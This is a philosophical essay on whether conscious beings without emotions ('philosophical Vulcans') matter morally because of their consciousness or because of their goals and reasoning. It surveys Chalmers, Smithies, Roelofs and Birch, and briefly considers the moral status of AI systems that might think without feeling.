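# Do Emotionless Conscious Beings Matter for Their Consciousness or for Their Goals and Reasoning?

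## What the case of a conscious being without feelings is meant to show

A philosophical Vulcan is an imagined being that is conscious but cannot feel pleasure, pain, joy, fear or any other emotion. David Chalmers, who introduced Vulcans in his 2022 book *Reality+*, uses them in *Sentience and Moral Status* to attack the popular view in ethics that a being matters morally only if it can feel good or bad. He judges that killing a Vulcan would be roughly as bad as killing a human. Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, denies that Vulcans matter for their own sake, but admits that he finds that judgment intuitively appealing.

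Why people judge this way is less clear. The Vulcans in these discussions have experiences, but they also do science, support families and make plans, so a reader who wants to protect them may be responding to their plans rather than their experiences.

### Moral status and consciousness

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Smashing a robot vacuum cleaner may wrong its owner but not the machine, whereas hurting a dog wrongs the dog. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (Willem van der Deijl, 2025) uses similar examples to make this distinction. Philosophers who think moral status comes in degrees give ordinary adult humans full moral status and call anything less "partial moral status". Many people would put dogs in the partial category. Full status brings a very strong presumption against interference. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status*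 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is normally wrong to kill a being with full status even to save several others.

A welfare subject is a being for which things can go well or badly. Chalmers finds it plausible that beings have moral status because they are welfare subjects, and Smithies assumes that all and only welfare subjects have it. Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, mentions the option that moral status doesn't require welfare, so an unfeeling being might have a right to be left alone without having any welfare.

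In this debate, consciousness means subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Chalmers distinguishes several kinds of consciousness. Sensory consciousness includes seeing and hearing. Affective consciousness, or affect, includes every experience that feels good or bad, and philosophers call this good or bad quality valence. Cognitive consciousness is the experience of thinking, as when one follows a proof, and agentive consciousness is the experience of acting, as when one reaches for a cup.

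Affect includes more than bodily pleasure and pain. Smithies borrows the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of an injured motorcyclist who has taken so strong an anaesthetic that he has no sensations, but is still pleased to have survived. His pleasure is affect without sensation, so a being capable of it would not be a Vulcan.

Some authors use "sentience" for consciousness in general, and others use it only for affect. Two philosophers can therefore both say that sentience is what matters and still disagree about whether Vulcans matter.

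### Zombies, Vulcans and Mr Spock

A philosophical zombie functions much like a human but has no consciousness. Philosophers use zombies to ask whether consciousness is needed for moral status. They use Vulcans to ask the narrower question of whether affect is needed, since a Vulcan has perceptions, thoughts and actions and lacks only affect. Galen Strawson described an earlier version of the idea in 1994, the "Aldebaranians", who have beliefs and sensations but no affect. In 1999, Peter Carruthers described Phenumb, a character who still feels pain but has no feelings connected with his desires.

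The name "Vulcan" comes from *Star Trek*, whose Vulcans prize logic and suppress emotion. They do not meet the philosophical definition because, as Chalmers points out, they have emotions that they have learned to control, go through bouts of wild emotion every few years, and can presumably feel physical pain and pleasure. Mr Spock is also half human. A reader who pictures Spock is imagining someone with a faint emotional life, and Smithies warns that this makes the moral verdict too easy to reach.

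No known human is a philosophical Vulcan either. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels no pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of good feelings. People with anhedonia, a syndrome that often accompanies depression, have a reduced capacity for pleasure, sometimes drastically reduced, but they can still suffer.

Vulcans are possible only if some experiences carry no trace of feeling. Shepherd grants that human thought is full of feeling (curiosity, the sense of effort, the small satisfaction when an idea comes easily), but he doubts that thought and feeling are linked in every possible mind. Chalmers adds that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem to have no emotional tone, and that standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point between good and bad. Smithies accepts that the definition of a Vulcan is coherent, though he disagrees with Chalmers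 on nearly everything else in this debate.

### From "affect is not needed" to "consciousness suffices"

The inference under examination runs as follows.

Vulcans are conscious beings who have no affect but are supposed to matter morally for their own sake. The case is meant to show that affect is not needed for moral status and that consciousness is enough for it.

The conclusion combines the claim that affect is not necessary for mattering with the claim that consciousness is enough, and the two need different kinds of support. One example can establish the first. If a Vulcan is possible and matters for its own sake, then affect is not needed, whatever else the Vulcan is like. But one impressive example cannot establish that consciousness is enough, because that claim covers every conscious being, including the simplest.

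On the usual verdict, the Vulcan is conscious and has moral status but lacks affect. This contradicts the claim that moral status requires affect. It is equally consistent with three other claims: that consciousness guarantees moral status, that consciousness guarantees it together with whatever other traits the Vulcan has, and that those other traits guarantee it with or without consciousness. We cannot use the case to decide among these three, because the Vulcan has both consciousness and the other traits.

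Smithies illustrates the difficulty with a creature he calls the Blob, which drifts on the ocean floor, perceives and thinks a little, and is indifferent to everything, including whether it continues to exist. The Blob is conscious and has no affect, so it meets the official definition of a Vulcan. Yet Smithies finds the claim that every conscious being is a welfare subject much less plausible when he thinks of Blobs than when he thinks of Vulcans who live like humans. A passive perceiver, a mind that has perceptual experiences and nothing else, would also meet the definition.

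Chalmers argues at length that a being can have moral status without affect, but he holds only tentatively that consciousness is enough. He is unsure whether a simple capacity to experience light or sound would give a being any moral status, and he suspects that Vulcans matter morally because they experience thinking and acting. So he concedes that the verdict on Vulcans depends on more than whether they are conscious.

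Chalmers supports the claim about affect by saying how terrible it would be to kill a Vulcan, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against inferring a being's moral status from the wrongness of an act. It may be worse for a parent to kill her own child than a stranger's, even though the two children have the same moral status. The wrongness of killing a Vulcan therefore counts against an affective requirement for moral status only if the killing wrongs the Vulcan. Chalmers thinks it does, since his judgment doesn't change when he stipulates that the death affects no other being with moral status.

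### What the usual description adds

The definition of a Vulcan mentions only consciousness and the absence of affect, but the usual description adds much more. Chalmers gives his Vulcans long-term goals, such as advancing science, and smaller projects that serve them, so they must be able to plan. They judge their goals to be valuable and important, and they may act from self-interest. They have families and careers to look after, and in *Reality+* he allows that they might want to make money. They tell others what they value, so they can speak. In his trolley cases, where someone must choose whom a runaway vehicle will kill, a Vulcan takes the place of a human, and the reader naturally assumes that it has a human-like body and would otherwise have gone on living.

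The online essay *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp* shows how readily projects enter the description of a conscious being without feelings. It answers that, intuitively, Vulcans would have moral status, then mentions both their rich inner experience and their projects, such as making great works of art or furthering philosophy.

In an experiment, a trait of this sort would be a confound, something that accompanies the factor under test and may be the real cause of the result. Suppose a woman stops fertilising a sickly houseplant and moves it to the kitchen windowsill, where it recovers. She can conclude that it did not need the fertiliser. But she cannot conclude that the sunlight revived it, because in the kitchen she also began watering it whenever she filled the kettle. It may have needed the light, the water, or both. In the Vulcan case, affect corresponds to the fertiliser, consciousness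 to the light, and the goals and reasoning to the water.

Shepherd worries that defenders of the view that any conscious being matters may have mistaken the value of cognitive sophistication for the value of a bundle of experiences that feel neither good nor bad. Confirming this suspicion would take further cases. Even if it were confirmed, consciousness could still be relevant, since the plant may have needed both consciousness and cognitive sophistication to matter. Chalmers has a roughly similar intuition. Desires without affect seem to him enough for moral status in a conscious creature, but he does not have the same intuition about a zombie with the same desires.

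The phrase "goals and reasoning" is loose and covers at least desire, rational agency and personhood. On a common account, which Smithies takes from Robert Stalnaker and rejects, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A cat scratching at a closed door seems to have a desire in this sense. A rational agent must also be able to weigh reasons, and to endorse a goal on reflection or give it up. Jonathan Birch, whom Shepherd quotes, traces the Vulcan's morally important interests to this ability to endorse goals on reflection.

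Philosophers often use "moral person" to mean a being with full moral status, and in that sense, saying that a Vulcan has full status because it is a person explains nothing. Personhood could explain the Vulcan's status only if it meant some set of capacities, such as an awareness of oneself as lasting through time and an ability to give and ask for reasons. The choice of capacities matters because a newborn baby wants milk but cannot endorse a project, yet common opinion gives it full moral status. The literature on artificial minds is similarly divided. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites separate proposals based on complex preferences and goals, on the capacities needed for moral agency, and on conditions for personhood.

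### The resonance constraint

The Vulcan's goals are central to the case because of a widely accepted principle about welfare. In Peter Railton's 1986 formulation, a person's good needs "a connection with what he would find in some degree compelling or attractive" if he were thinking rationally and knew what he was dealing with. Philosophers call this the resonance constraint, or the alienation constraint. James Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates it with a woman named Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. A theory on which all of these are good in themselves for Ann would alienate her from her own good.

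Under the constraint, nothing could be good for a passive perceiver, however vivid its experiences, because it finds nothing compelling or attractive. Something could be good for a Vulcan if its judgment that science is important counts as finding science compelling. Anyone who accepts the constraint and thinks that Vulcans have welfare therefore has to explain that welfare partly by their goals and value judgments, not by experience alone. Chalmers avoids this conclusion because he is not much inclined to accept the constraint. He thinks consciousness can be valuable for a being that has no attitude towards it.

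Philosophers also disagree about how to read Railton's words. On one popular reading, a thing is good for you only if you value it. Fanciullo objects that babies, cats and dogs seem unable to value anything, though their happiness and health are surely good for them. He proposes that Railton's remark requires affective engagement, which is some positive feeling in connection with the supposed good. Vulcans have no positive feelings, so on his reading nothing could be good for them, whatever their goals. Much of the disagreement about Vulcans is over whether an unemotional judgment that something is important can take the place of a feeling.

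### Four views of the verdict

Philosophers explain the Vulcan verdict, or explain it away, using four competing positions on what gives a being moral status. The names of these positions vary by author.

- According to consciousness sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it can be conscious; Shepherd calls this broad sentientism and Smithies calls it inclusive sentientism.
- According to motivational sentientism, which Luke Roelofs proposed in response to Chalmers, a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it.
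- According to the agency view, goals, desires or rational agency can give a being moral status even if it has no consciousness, and Shepherd's word for the denial that consciousness is needed is non-necessitarianism.
- According to affective sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it can have affect; Smithies writes "hedonic sentientism", Shepherd "valence sentientism", Chalmers in early presentations "narrow sentientism", and *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) simply has "sentientism".

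## The view that any conscious being matters

Consciousness sentientism stays closest to the Vulcan verdict, holding that Vulcans matter because they are conscious. Chalmers defends this view in *Reality+*. He first uses zombies to argue that beings without consciousness do not matter, then uses Vulcans to argue that conscious beings without affect do. His later paper *Sentience and Moral Status* makes both arguments more cautiously. Oxford University Press plans to publish it in December 2026 in the collection *The Importance of Being Conscious*.

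### The zombie trolley problem

Imagine you are driving a runaway trolley. If you do nothing, it will kill a conscious human on the track ahead. If you switch tracks, it will kill five zombies. Leaving aside any use the zombies might have for others, what should you do? When Chalmers has polled people about this case, most have said you should switch tracks and kill the zombies. A minority would kill the human because they think zombies count for as much as humans do.

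The later paper has three versions of the problem, and Chalmers is less confident about each than about the one before.

- With one human on one track and one zombie on the other, he strongly judges that you should save the human. The two are otherwise as alike as possible, so this suggests that consciousness counts for something.
- With one human against five zombies, he has a weaker but still "reasonably strong" judgment that you should save the human. Five beings with full moral status would outweigh one, so this suggests that zombies fall short of full status.
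- With one conscious chicken against a whole planet of humanoid zombies, his intuitions are "quite unclear". If zombies had no moral status at all, their number would make no difference and you should save the chicken.

In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken. A thousand zombies then have the same expected moral weight as one chicken, and a planet of eight billion zombies has the same expected weight as eight million chickens. Someone who thinks zombies almost certainly don't matter should therefore still spare the planet.

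But he also takes seriously the possibility that zombies have some moral status because of their intelligence, rationality or agency. Many environmentalists think a tree matters for its own sake to some degree, and if a tree can matter without consciousness, presumably a zombie can too. In *Reality+* he held that a thing with no capacity for consciousness, now or ever, has no moral status. In the later paper he thinks it would "not be unreasonable" to hold that a being without consciousness could have partial, and perhaps even full, moral status.

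Peter Singer, a philosopher of animal ethics, holds that only beings capable of suffering or enjoyment have interests. He could also choose to save the human from the trolley, so Chalmers needs a case with a different victim to argue against him.

### The Vulcan trolley problem

Chalmers therefore replaces the zombies on the track with Vulcans, and his judgments become firm. He thinks you should not kill five Vulcans to save one human. In *Reality+* he finds it obvious that you may not kill a whole planet of Vulcans to save one human. When the choice is between one Vulcan and one human, he thinks the two lives matter about equally, though affect might decide the choice if, for example, the human could expect a very happy future.

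He also describes a case in which only a Vulcan's life is at stake. You can save an hour on your way to work by killing the Vulcan, and he thinks doing so would be monstrous.

These cases support claims of different strength. If moral weights add up, refusing to kill five Vulcans to save one human implies only that a Vulcan has at least a fifth of a human's moral weight. Refusing to kill eight billion implies almost nothing about the weight of each. The case about saving an hour's travel shows even less, since anything of modest value outweighs an hour, and Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience. The one-to-one comparison, which gives the least dramatic verdict, is therefore the main support for the claim that Vulcans matter about as much as humans.

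A Vulcan who wants to go on living might matter because of that desire. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines a Vulcan who is indifferent to whether it lives, and he judges that killing it would still be monstrous. He infers that something besides affect and the satisfaction of desires must matter. But a Vulcan can be indifferent to death and still want to finish a proof, and killing it would frustrate that desire. The inference would be safe only if the Vulcan had no desires at all, and few readers will imagine such a Vulcan.

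In 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, an interview from before the book came out, host Robert Wiblin said he shared the intuition about Vulcans but distrusted it. He suspected that people imagine the Vulcan as having some feelings, worry about a culture that permits killing, or expect the victims to fight back. His co-host Arden Koehler pointed out that all of this applies to zombies too, yet she would hesitate much more over killing five Vulcans than five zombies. Wiblin answered that people picture the zombies as objects and the Vulcans as agents. If he is right, some of the difference between the two verdicts may come from how the cases are described, because a zombie pursues goals as effectively as a Vulcan does.

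Chalmers also argued in the interview against measuring a life's value by adding up its feelings. Suppose a Vulcan gained the capacity to suffer and suffered occasionally, but never felt pleasure. The sum of its feelings would be negative, and killing it would reduce the suffering in the world, but Chalmers thinks killing it would still be monstrous. Koehler replied that someone could accept this and still hold that only beings capable of affect have moral status. Affective sentientism is a view about which beings matter, and it does not imply that a life with more pain than pleasure is worthless.

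### Humans with a narrow range of feeling

Chalmers calls his initial judgment about Vulcans "something of a brute intuition", and he offers an argument for it. He asks us to consider conscious humans whose good and bad feelings are all extremely faint.

Suppose an ordinary person's range of feeling is 100, and three other people, otherwise as similar as possible, have ranges of 10, 1 and 0. The person with a range of 0 is a Vulcan. Affective sentientism gives the Vulcan no moral weight, so its defenders have to decide how much weight to give the people with ranges of 10 and 1.

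| Range of feeling | Weight if any feeling at all gives full status | Weight if status is proportional to feeling | Weight if feeling makes no difference to status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose first that any feeling at all gives a being full moral status. A person could then lose 99 of the 100 points without mattering any less, but would stop mattering after losing the last one. Chalmers asks how such a tiny difference in feeling could make such a huge moral difference.

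If status is instead proportional to feeling, a person with a tenth of the usual range of feeling has a tenth of the usual weight, and you should save one ordinary person rather than nine such people. Some people do have a much narrower range of feeling than others. Chalmers thinks the view that they matter much less is obviously false, "and indeed monstrous".

An affective sentientist could try to avoid both results by letting moral weight rise steeply at first and then level off as range increases. If a person with range *r* has a weight of 100 × *r* / (*r* + 0.1), the weights for ranges of 100, 10 and 1 are about 99.9, 99 and 91. They fall to 50 at a range of 0.1, to about 9 at 0.01, and to 0 for the Vulcan. There is no sudden drop, and people with muted feelings count for nearly as much as anyone else. Chalmers could still raise the milder objection that differences between such faint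 feelings shouldn't matter so much.

Another option is to accept the sudden drop and deny that the last step is tiny. The person with a range of 1 can still be slightly glad or sorry about what happens, while the Vulcan cannot be either. Philosophers often treat consciousness this way. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, observes that they usually discuss sentience as an on/off matter, with differences of degree only among beings that already have it. An affective sentientist can say the same about affect.

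The argument also leaves the confound in place, since everyone in the series keeps their goals, reasoning and human relationships.

### A parallel series for consciousness

A similar series raises a problem for the view that moral status requires consciousness. Imagine four people who behave alike but whose experience as a whole gets dimmer from one to the next, with levels of 100, 10, 1 and 0. The person at 0 is a zombie, and *Reality+* holds that zombies have no moral status. If the other three have full status, losing the last faint experience means losing all moral status. If status is proportional to consciousness, a dimly conscious person who works, jokes and raises children like anyone else has only a small fraction of the usual status.

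Chalmers finds it arguable that a minimally conscious creature, perhaps an ant, has only minimal moral status. It is much harder to accept that less conscious people have lower moral status than other people. Few would say that someone blind from birth matters less for having no visual experience, and a reader who denies that people with muted feelings matter less will probably want to say the same about people with muted experience.

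He might object that such people are impossible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he discusses replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. He finds it hard to believe that the person would pass through half consciousness and quarter consciousness while behaving exactly as before. But this is a claim about what would happen if someone actually replaced the neurons. In the zombie trolley problem, we only have to imagine a being with no consciousness, whether or not one could exist. If we can use that being in a moral argument, we can also use a nearly unconscious one.

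Chalmers's best reply is probably that the last step is not small, because when the final experience goes, there is no longer anyone for whom things can be one way or another. This is reasonable, but it has the same form as the affective sentientist's reply about the last trace of feeling. Each side thinks that its last step removes what makes anything matter, and we cannot tell from a series of fading cases which side is right. I think the narrow-range argument shows a real weakness in affective sentientism, but one that Chalmers's view shares.

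### Which kinds of consciousness count

In the later paper, Chalmers admits that he wavered in *Reality+* between the claim that all and only conscious beings have moral status and the weaker claim that only conscious beings have it. He is confident that affective consciousness is enough for moral status. He is reasonably confident that cognitive and agentive consciousness are each enough, and he thinks they give the Vulcan its moral status. He is only somewhat inclined to say that sensory consciousness is enough.

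Chalmers had already moved in this direction in the 80,000 Hours interview. Wiblin described a computer that consciously sees and hears but feels nothing and does nothing, and said he no longer had the intuition that turning it off would be bad. Chalmers partly agreed, suggesting that sensory consciousness might bring only minimal status, while thought and reflection might put a being in "a different league".

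The paper ends up with a two-level view, which Chalmers finds "at least somewhat attractive":

- A being has at least partial moral status if and only if it has consciousness of some kind.
- A being has full moral status if and only if it has cognitive consciousness.

If purely sensory minds don't matter at all, he would retreat to the view that affective, cognitive or agentive consciousness gives a being moral status, rather than to affective sentientism.

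Requiring conscious thought for full status also creates problems. Chalmers notes that some non-human animals may think consciously, in which case they would have full status unless he added further conditions. Newborn babies, by contrast, would have only partial status unless they already think consciously or their future capacity to do so counts. A third series raises another problem. In it, perception stays vivid while conscious thought fades from 100 to 10, 1 and 0. On the two-level view, a person keeps full status as long as any conscious thought remains, then drops to partial status. This drop is smaller than the affective sentientist's drop to nothing, but it raises the same question of why such a tiny difference should change a person's status.

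Chalmers concedes part of the charge of confounding when he adopts the two-level view. He accepts that Vulcans have something important that simpler conscious beings lack, so his verdict on Vulcans gives little support to the claim that every conscious being matters. But he does not concede that this is separate from consciousness. He can say that Vulcans matter because of what it is like for them to think, since the experience of following a proof is as much a part of consciousness as the experience of seeing red.

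However, the confound remains, because a Vulcan who consciously follows a proof is also reasoning, and a zombie could do the same reasoning without the experience. To isolate the experience of thinking, it would be better to compare a Vulcan with a Z-Vulcan, a being with the same goals and reasoning but no consciousness and no false claims to have feelings. Comparing a human with a zombie doesn't isolate that experience, because the human also has affect.

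The two-level view helps with an objection that Shepherd makes to *Reality+*, where Chalmers stressed that a Vulcan has a "rich conscious life". Shepherd asks how richness could make the difference. If a faint experience of brightness has no value, and neither does an experience of a sound or a texture, it is unclear why enough of them together would be valuable. Chalmers can answer that conscious thought is a different kind of experience from these, but he would then need to explain why that kind matters so much more.

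### Why consciousness would matter

Since Chalmers ties moral status to welfare, he needs to explain why welfare requires consciousness. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse, would explain it easily. But he rejects hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like while cutting them off from the world. He thinks two people can have the same experiences and yet one can be worse off because the machine is deceiving her.

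Other theories of welfare count satisfied desires, knowledge or friendship as good for a person. These theories don't explain why consciousness is necessary, since a being could apparently have unconscious desires and knowledge. In a proposal he calls speculative, Chalmers says that such things have value only for a conscious being, because nothing can be meaningful to a being that isn't conscious. On this view, consciousness need not be the only good thing in a life, but nothing else in the life would be good for anyone without it.

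Chalmers adds an optional further step that appeals to acquaintance, which is direct awareness of something rather than knowledge of it through description or inference. You are acquainted with your own headache in a way that your doctor is not. He suggests that every conscious being is acquainted with something, if only features of its own mind, and that this is why things can be "something to" it.

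Smithies objects to the earlier version of this explanation, given in *Reality+*, on which consciousness is the ground of all value. He argues that even if we restrict the claim to what is good or bad for someone, it only restates what it was meant to explain, that nothing can be good for an unconscious being. The appeal to acquaintance is an attempt to supply the missing reason.

Shepherd considers acquaintance the best explanation available to someone who thinks that consciousness matters apart from affect, but he has several doubts about it. One version holds that acquaintance is valuable in itself. Shepherd objects that he is acquainted with the slight breeze on his arm, the straightness of his back and his memory of walking to a café a few minutes earlier, yet none of these experiences seems morally important.

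Another version holds that what matters is acquaintance with valuable things. Many philosophers think that we are acquainted only with our own experiences, and a Vulcan's experiences include no joy or relief. Shepherd suggests that a few experiences without feeling might be valuable, such as a sense of selflessness in deep meditation or the experience of performing an action perfectly, but these are too rare to explain why a Vulcan would matter as much as a human.

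If we can also be acquainted with things outside our experience, a Vulcan might be acquainted with a beautiful sunset or a friend's kindness. But Shepherd takes a test from the philosopher Matt Duncan, on which you are acquainted with a thing only if you cannot doubt that it exists and can rule out every sceptical scenario in which it doesn't. The sunset and the kindness fail this test, because you could be dreaming the sunset and the friend could be an illusion. The self may pass, and Shepherd leaves open whether some moral facts do. He also asks why acquaintance should be the only kind of contact with value that matters. For example, a zombie might know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and plan its life accordingly.

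Chalmers can avoid some of these difficulties, because his version only requires a being to be acquainted with something, valuable or not, so that there is a subject for whom other things can be good. But a mind that experiences only a faint light meets this condition as well as a Vulcan does. The explanation therefore supports the claim he is least sure of, that any consciousness brings some moral status. It does not explain why conscious thought should bring full status.

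### AI systems that might think before they feel

Chalmers expects the choice between the two kinds of sentientism to matter little for animals, since affect seems to be among the most primitive kinds of consciousness and animals that are conscious at all can probably feel pain. He thinks it could matter a great deal for AI systems. Engineers have standard ways of building analogues of perception and thought. Researchers have also proposed what a system would need to be conscious, such as a model of itself and of the world, and a workspace that shares information across the system. A system with all these features might have sensory and perhaps cognitive consciousness without any affect. Some people equate affect with the reward signals used to train AI systems, but there is little agreement about this.

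If affective sentientism is true, a conscious AI system without affect would have no moral status, and developers might leave out affect on purpose to avoid causing harm. If Chalmers is right, they would be creating beings that matter and treating them as tools. He thinks a system with rich conscious thought and human-like rationality might have full moral status.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* recommends instead that we ask whether an AI has valenced states, meaning states that feel good or bad, because it is so hard to tell whether an AI is conscious. On Chalmers's view, asking this would lead us to overlook a conscious system that thinks but does not feel. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), researchers have done less work on signs of valence in AI systems than on signs of consciousness.

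## The view that conscious motivation is what matters

Luke Roelofs shares the intuition that Vulcans matter morally, but thinks they matter because of the conscious states that move them to act. Roelofs's paper *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans* appeared online in the *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* in 2022. As Chalmers describes it, Roelofs noticed that Vulcans are a problem for affective sentientism because they seem to have motivation without affect, and therefore advised affective sentientists to widen their view to include every conscious state that motivates.

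In a passage that Shepherd quotes, Roelofs says that the Vulcan case is persuasive because we see Vulcans as "agents like me, striving to pursue their interests", who can ask for empathy, receive it and extend it to others. Roelofs thereby accepts much of the charge of confounding. On Roelofs's view, people are right to judge that Vulcans matter, but they are judging conscious agents, whose consciousness and agency are both needed for them to matter. Their judgment therefore doesn't support the claim that a being matters merely because it has experiences.

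Roelofs also requires that the conscious states themselves motivate the being. Smithies describes human-like Vulcans as beings in whom "unconscious motivations combine with conscious thoughts and perceptions" to play the role that feelings play in us. A Vulcan chemist whose goals were all unconscious would see the laboratory and hear herself explain the next experiment, but nothing in her experience would present the experiment as worth doing. She would be a conscious agent but would fail Roelofs's test. Chalmers's Vulcans probably pass it, since they judge their goals to be important, presumably consciously.

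### What counts as motivation

Motivating conscious states include pleasures, pains and emotions. Chalmers's gloss, which Roelofs adopts, also includes conscious desires without affect and conscious judgments about value. Roelofs uses "motivation" in a subjective sense, in which a state motivates a being if it makes some prospect seem attractive to it or some action seem called for. Causing a movement is not enough. If your hand jerks back from a hot pan before you feel anything, no motivating state was at work. But if you remember a promise and see that you ought to phone your brother, you are in a motivating state even if you have no feelings about the call.

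The subjective meaning of "motivation" is important because unconscious processes also seem to drive behaviour. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, cites an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues in which people tried harder for larger sums of money than for smaller ones, even when the amounts appeared too briefly or faintly for them to see consciously. He regards the result as suggestive but not conclusive. If "motivation" meant whatever drives behaviour, such results would count directly against the claim that motivation requires consciousness. Roelofs can set them aside, because an amount that people never consciously see doesn't appear to them as a reason to try harder.

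With this meaning in place, the four views give different verdicts on beings that are easy to confuse.

| Does it have moral status? | If consciousness is enough | If conscious motivation is needed | If affect is needed | If agency is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulcan that consciously judges its goals important | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vulcan whose goals are all unconscious | Yes | No | No | Yes |
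| Passive perceiver | Yes | No | No | No |
| Z-Vulcan | No | No | No | Yes |

According to Shepherd, Roelofs is undecided about whether the Vulcan in the second row is possible, because some theories of how consciousness and motivation are connected would rule Vulcans out, and Roelofs finds these theories "neither obviously correct nor obviously false". If only feelings can make a prospect seem attractive, no Vulcan has motivating conscious states, and the practical difference between motivational and affective sentientism more or less disappears. Smithies thinks that only feelings can do this, and he says the main difference between his view and Roelofs's is that Roelofs is neutral on this point.

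### The argument from interests

Roelofs's argument for motivational sentientism runs roughly as follows:

1. A being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests.
2. A being's interests must be able to motivate it.
3. The kind of motivation involved in having interests requires consciousness.
4. Therefore, a being has moral status if and only if it can have motivating conscious states.

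Premise 2 is Roelofs's version of the resonance constraint, and it excludes passive perceivers. Premise 3, which Roelofs calls the "Basic Sentientist Commitment", excludes zombies. Most of the later criticism concerns Premise 3.

The premises as stated support only half of the conclusion. They imply that a being with no capacity for conscious motivation has no interests and therefore no moral status. Because premises 2 and 3 give only requirements for having interests, the argument does not establish the other half, that every being with conscious motivation has moral status. It needs that half to show that Vulcans have moral status.

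Roelofs supports this view by appealing to empathy. A being with motivating conscious states acts for reasons, at least from its own perspective, and we can adopt those reasons on its behalf. Suppose a Vulcan astronomer wants to complete a survey of faint stars. Empathising with her means recognising that the survey seems worth completing to her, and treating this as a reason to help. The being doesn't have to be able to ask for help. A stranded fish can't, but it would have something to ask for if it understood its situation, whereas a passive perceiver would have nothing to ask for however well it understood its own.

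The step from the astronomer to the fish goes beyond the Vulcan case. Someone who thinks Vulcans matter because they are "agents like me" may be responding to similarities such as language, long-term plans and the ability to return empathy. A very simple creature that consciously finds light attractive, has no feelings about it, and can neither plan nor reflect would test this better than the fish, because a conscious fish can probably suffer and affective sentientism would include it as well. Motivational sentientism implies that the simple creature has moral status. Few people are likely to have a firm intuition about it, so here the view depends on the argument about reasons, and the intuition about Vulcans adds little support.

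Smithies objects to premise 2 using David Lewis's example of a "madman" whose pain doesn't motivate him to relieve it. The pain is surely still bad for him, so he seems to have an interest that cannot motivate him. This counts against the premise but not necessarily against the conclusion, since the madman may have many other motivating experiences. Roelofs could weaken the premise to say that a being with interests must be able to be motivated by some of them, and the argument would still work. Chalmers objects to the conclusion because he thinks that some conscious beings with no motivation would matter, but he considers motivational sentientism "a much more tenable view than affective sentientism".

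### Registering success and failure

Birch also thinks that Vulcans matter because of their goals together with their consciousness, but he gives consciousness a different role. His paper is mainly about materialism, the view that consciousness is physical, and he wants a claim about the moral importance of consciousness that people with different ethical theories could accept. He therefore leaves open whether an unconscious being can have moral status. According to his "higher priority principle", interests that register in a being's conscious experience deserve more moral priority than the interests of a similarly behaving being with no consciousness. For example, if doctors discovered that a patient they had thought permanently unconscious sometimes has experiences, the patient's interest in food and water would deserve higher priority than it had seemed to.

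Birch arrives at this principle by trying to reconcile two intuitions. He thinks it would be wrong to destroy a Vulcan for no reason, and wrong to rank its interests below a human's simply because it lacks valence. This suggests that consciousness without affect can matter a great deal. But he also considers an animal whose only experience is like white noise. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the first conscious experiences, in the earliest networks of nerves, were something like this. Birch doubts that the white noise gives this animal's interests more moral weight than those of an animal that behaves the same way but has no experience at all.

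He explains the contrast by what the experiences are about. The Vulcan's interests come from its ability to endorse goals on reflection, so it has them even if it feels no joy at success or frustration at failure. It is also consciously aware of how its projects are going. The white-noise animal may need food and shelter, but nothing in its experience indicates whether it is getting them.

The proposal also explains why affect can look essential. A dog cannot endorse a research programme, so its interests show up in its experience through pleasure and pain. Birch compares this valence to a currency. Reflective beings can also come to value pleasant experiences for their own sake, as some people come to value money. Those pleasures are then among their interests as well as a sign of how their interests are faring.

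For Roelofs, consciousness presents a reason to act, whereas for Birch it registers how things turn out. Birch's account has difficulty with the case that started the debate, because a Vulcan that dies instantly in its sleep never experiences the failure of its projects. If each setback had to register in consciousness to count for more, being conscious would give the Vulcan no extra protection against such a death. Birch's wording allows a more generous reading, on which an interest gets higher priority if its progress generally registers, even when its final defeat does not.

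Shepherd asks why registration should have to be conscious. Consciously registering that the sun is setting doesn't seem valuable, and neither does consciously registering that one is imagining something rather than remembering it. If the Vulcan's interests have no moral importance without consciousness, and conscious registration generally has none either, it is unclear why combining the two should produce any.

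The examples are not decisive, because things that are worthless separately can be valuable together. For instance, a signature can transfer a house when it is on a contract, though it is worth nothing on a blank sheet. Shepherd considers this kind of answer, based on G. E. Moore's idea that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, and rejects it because zombies can register their interests too. A zombie chemist notices that an experiment has failed and revises her plans. Birch would say that she doesn't do this consciously, but Shepherd asks why that matters.

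Birch admits that he hasn't explained this. He leaves open that the importance of consciously experienced interests may be ethically basic, with no deeper explanation. But he thinks we can see the importance of consciousness if we consider a being that represents some things as good and others as bad, and ask whether it feels any of this. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts its behaviour in response to numerical rewards, represents value in some sense, but people usually assume that it feels nothing and that its interests have no moral significance.

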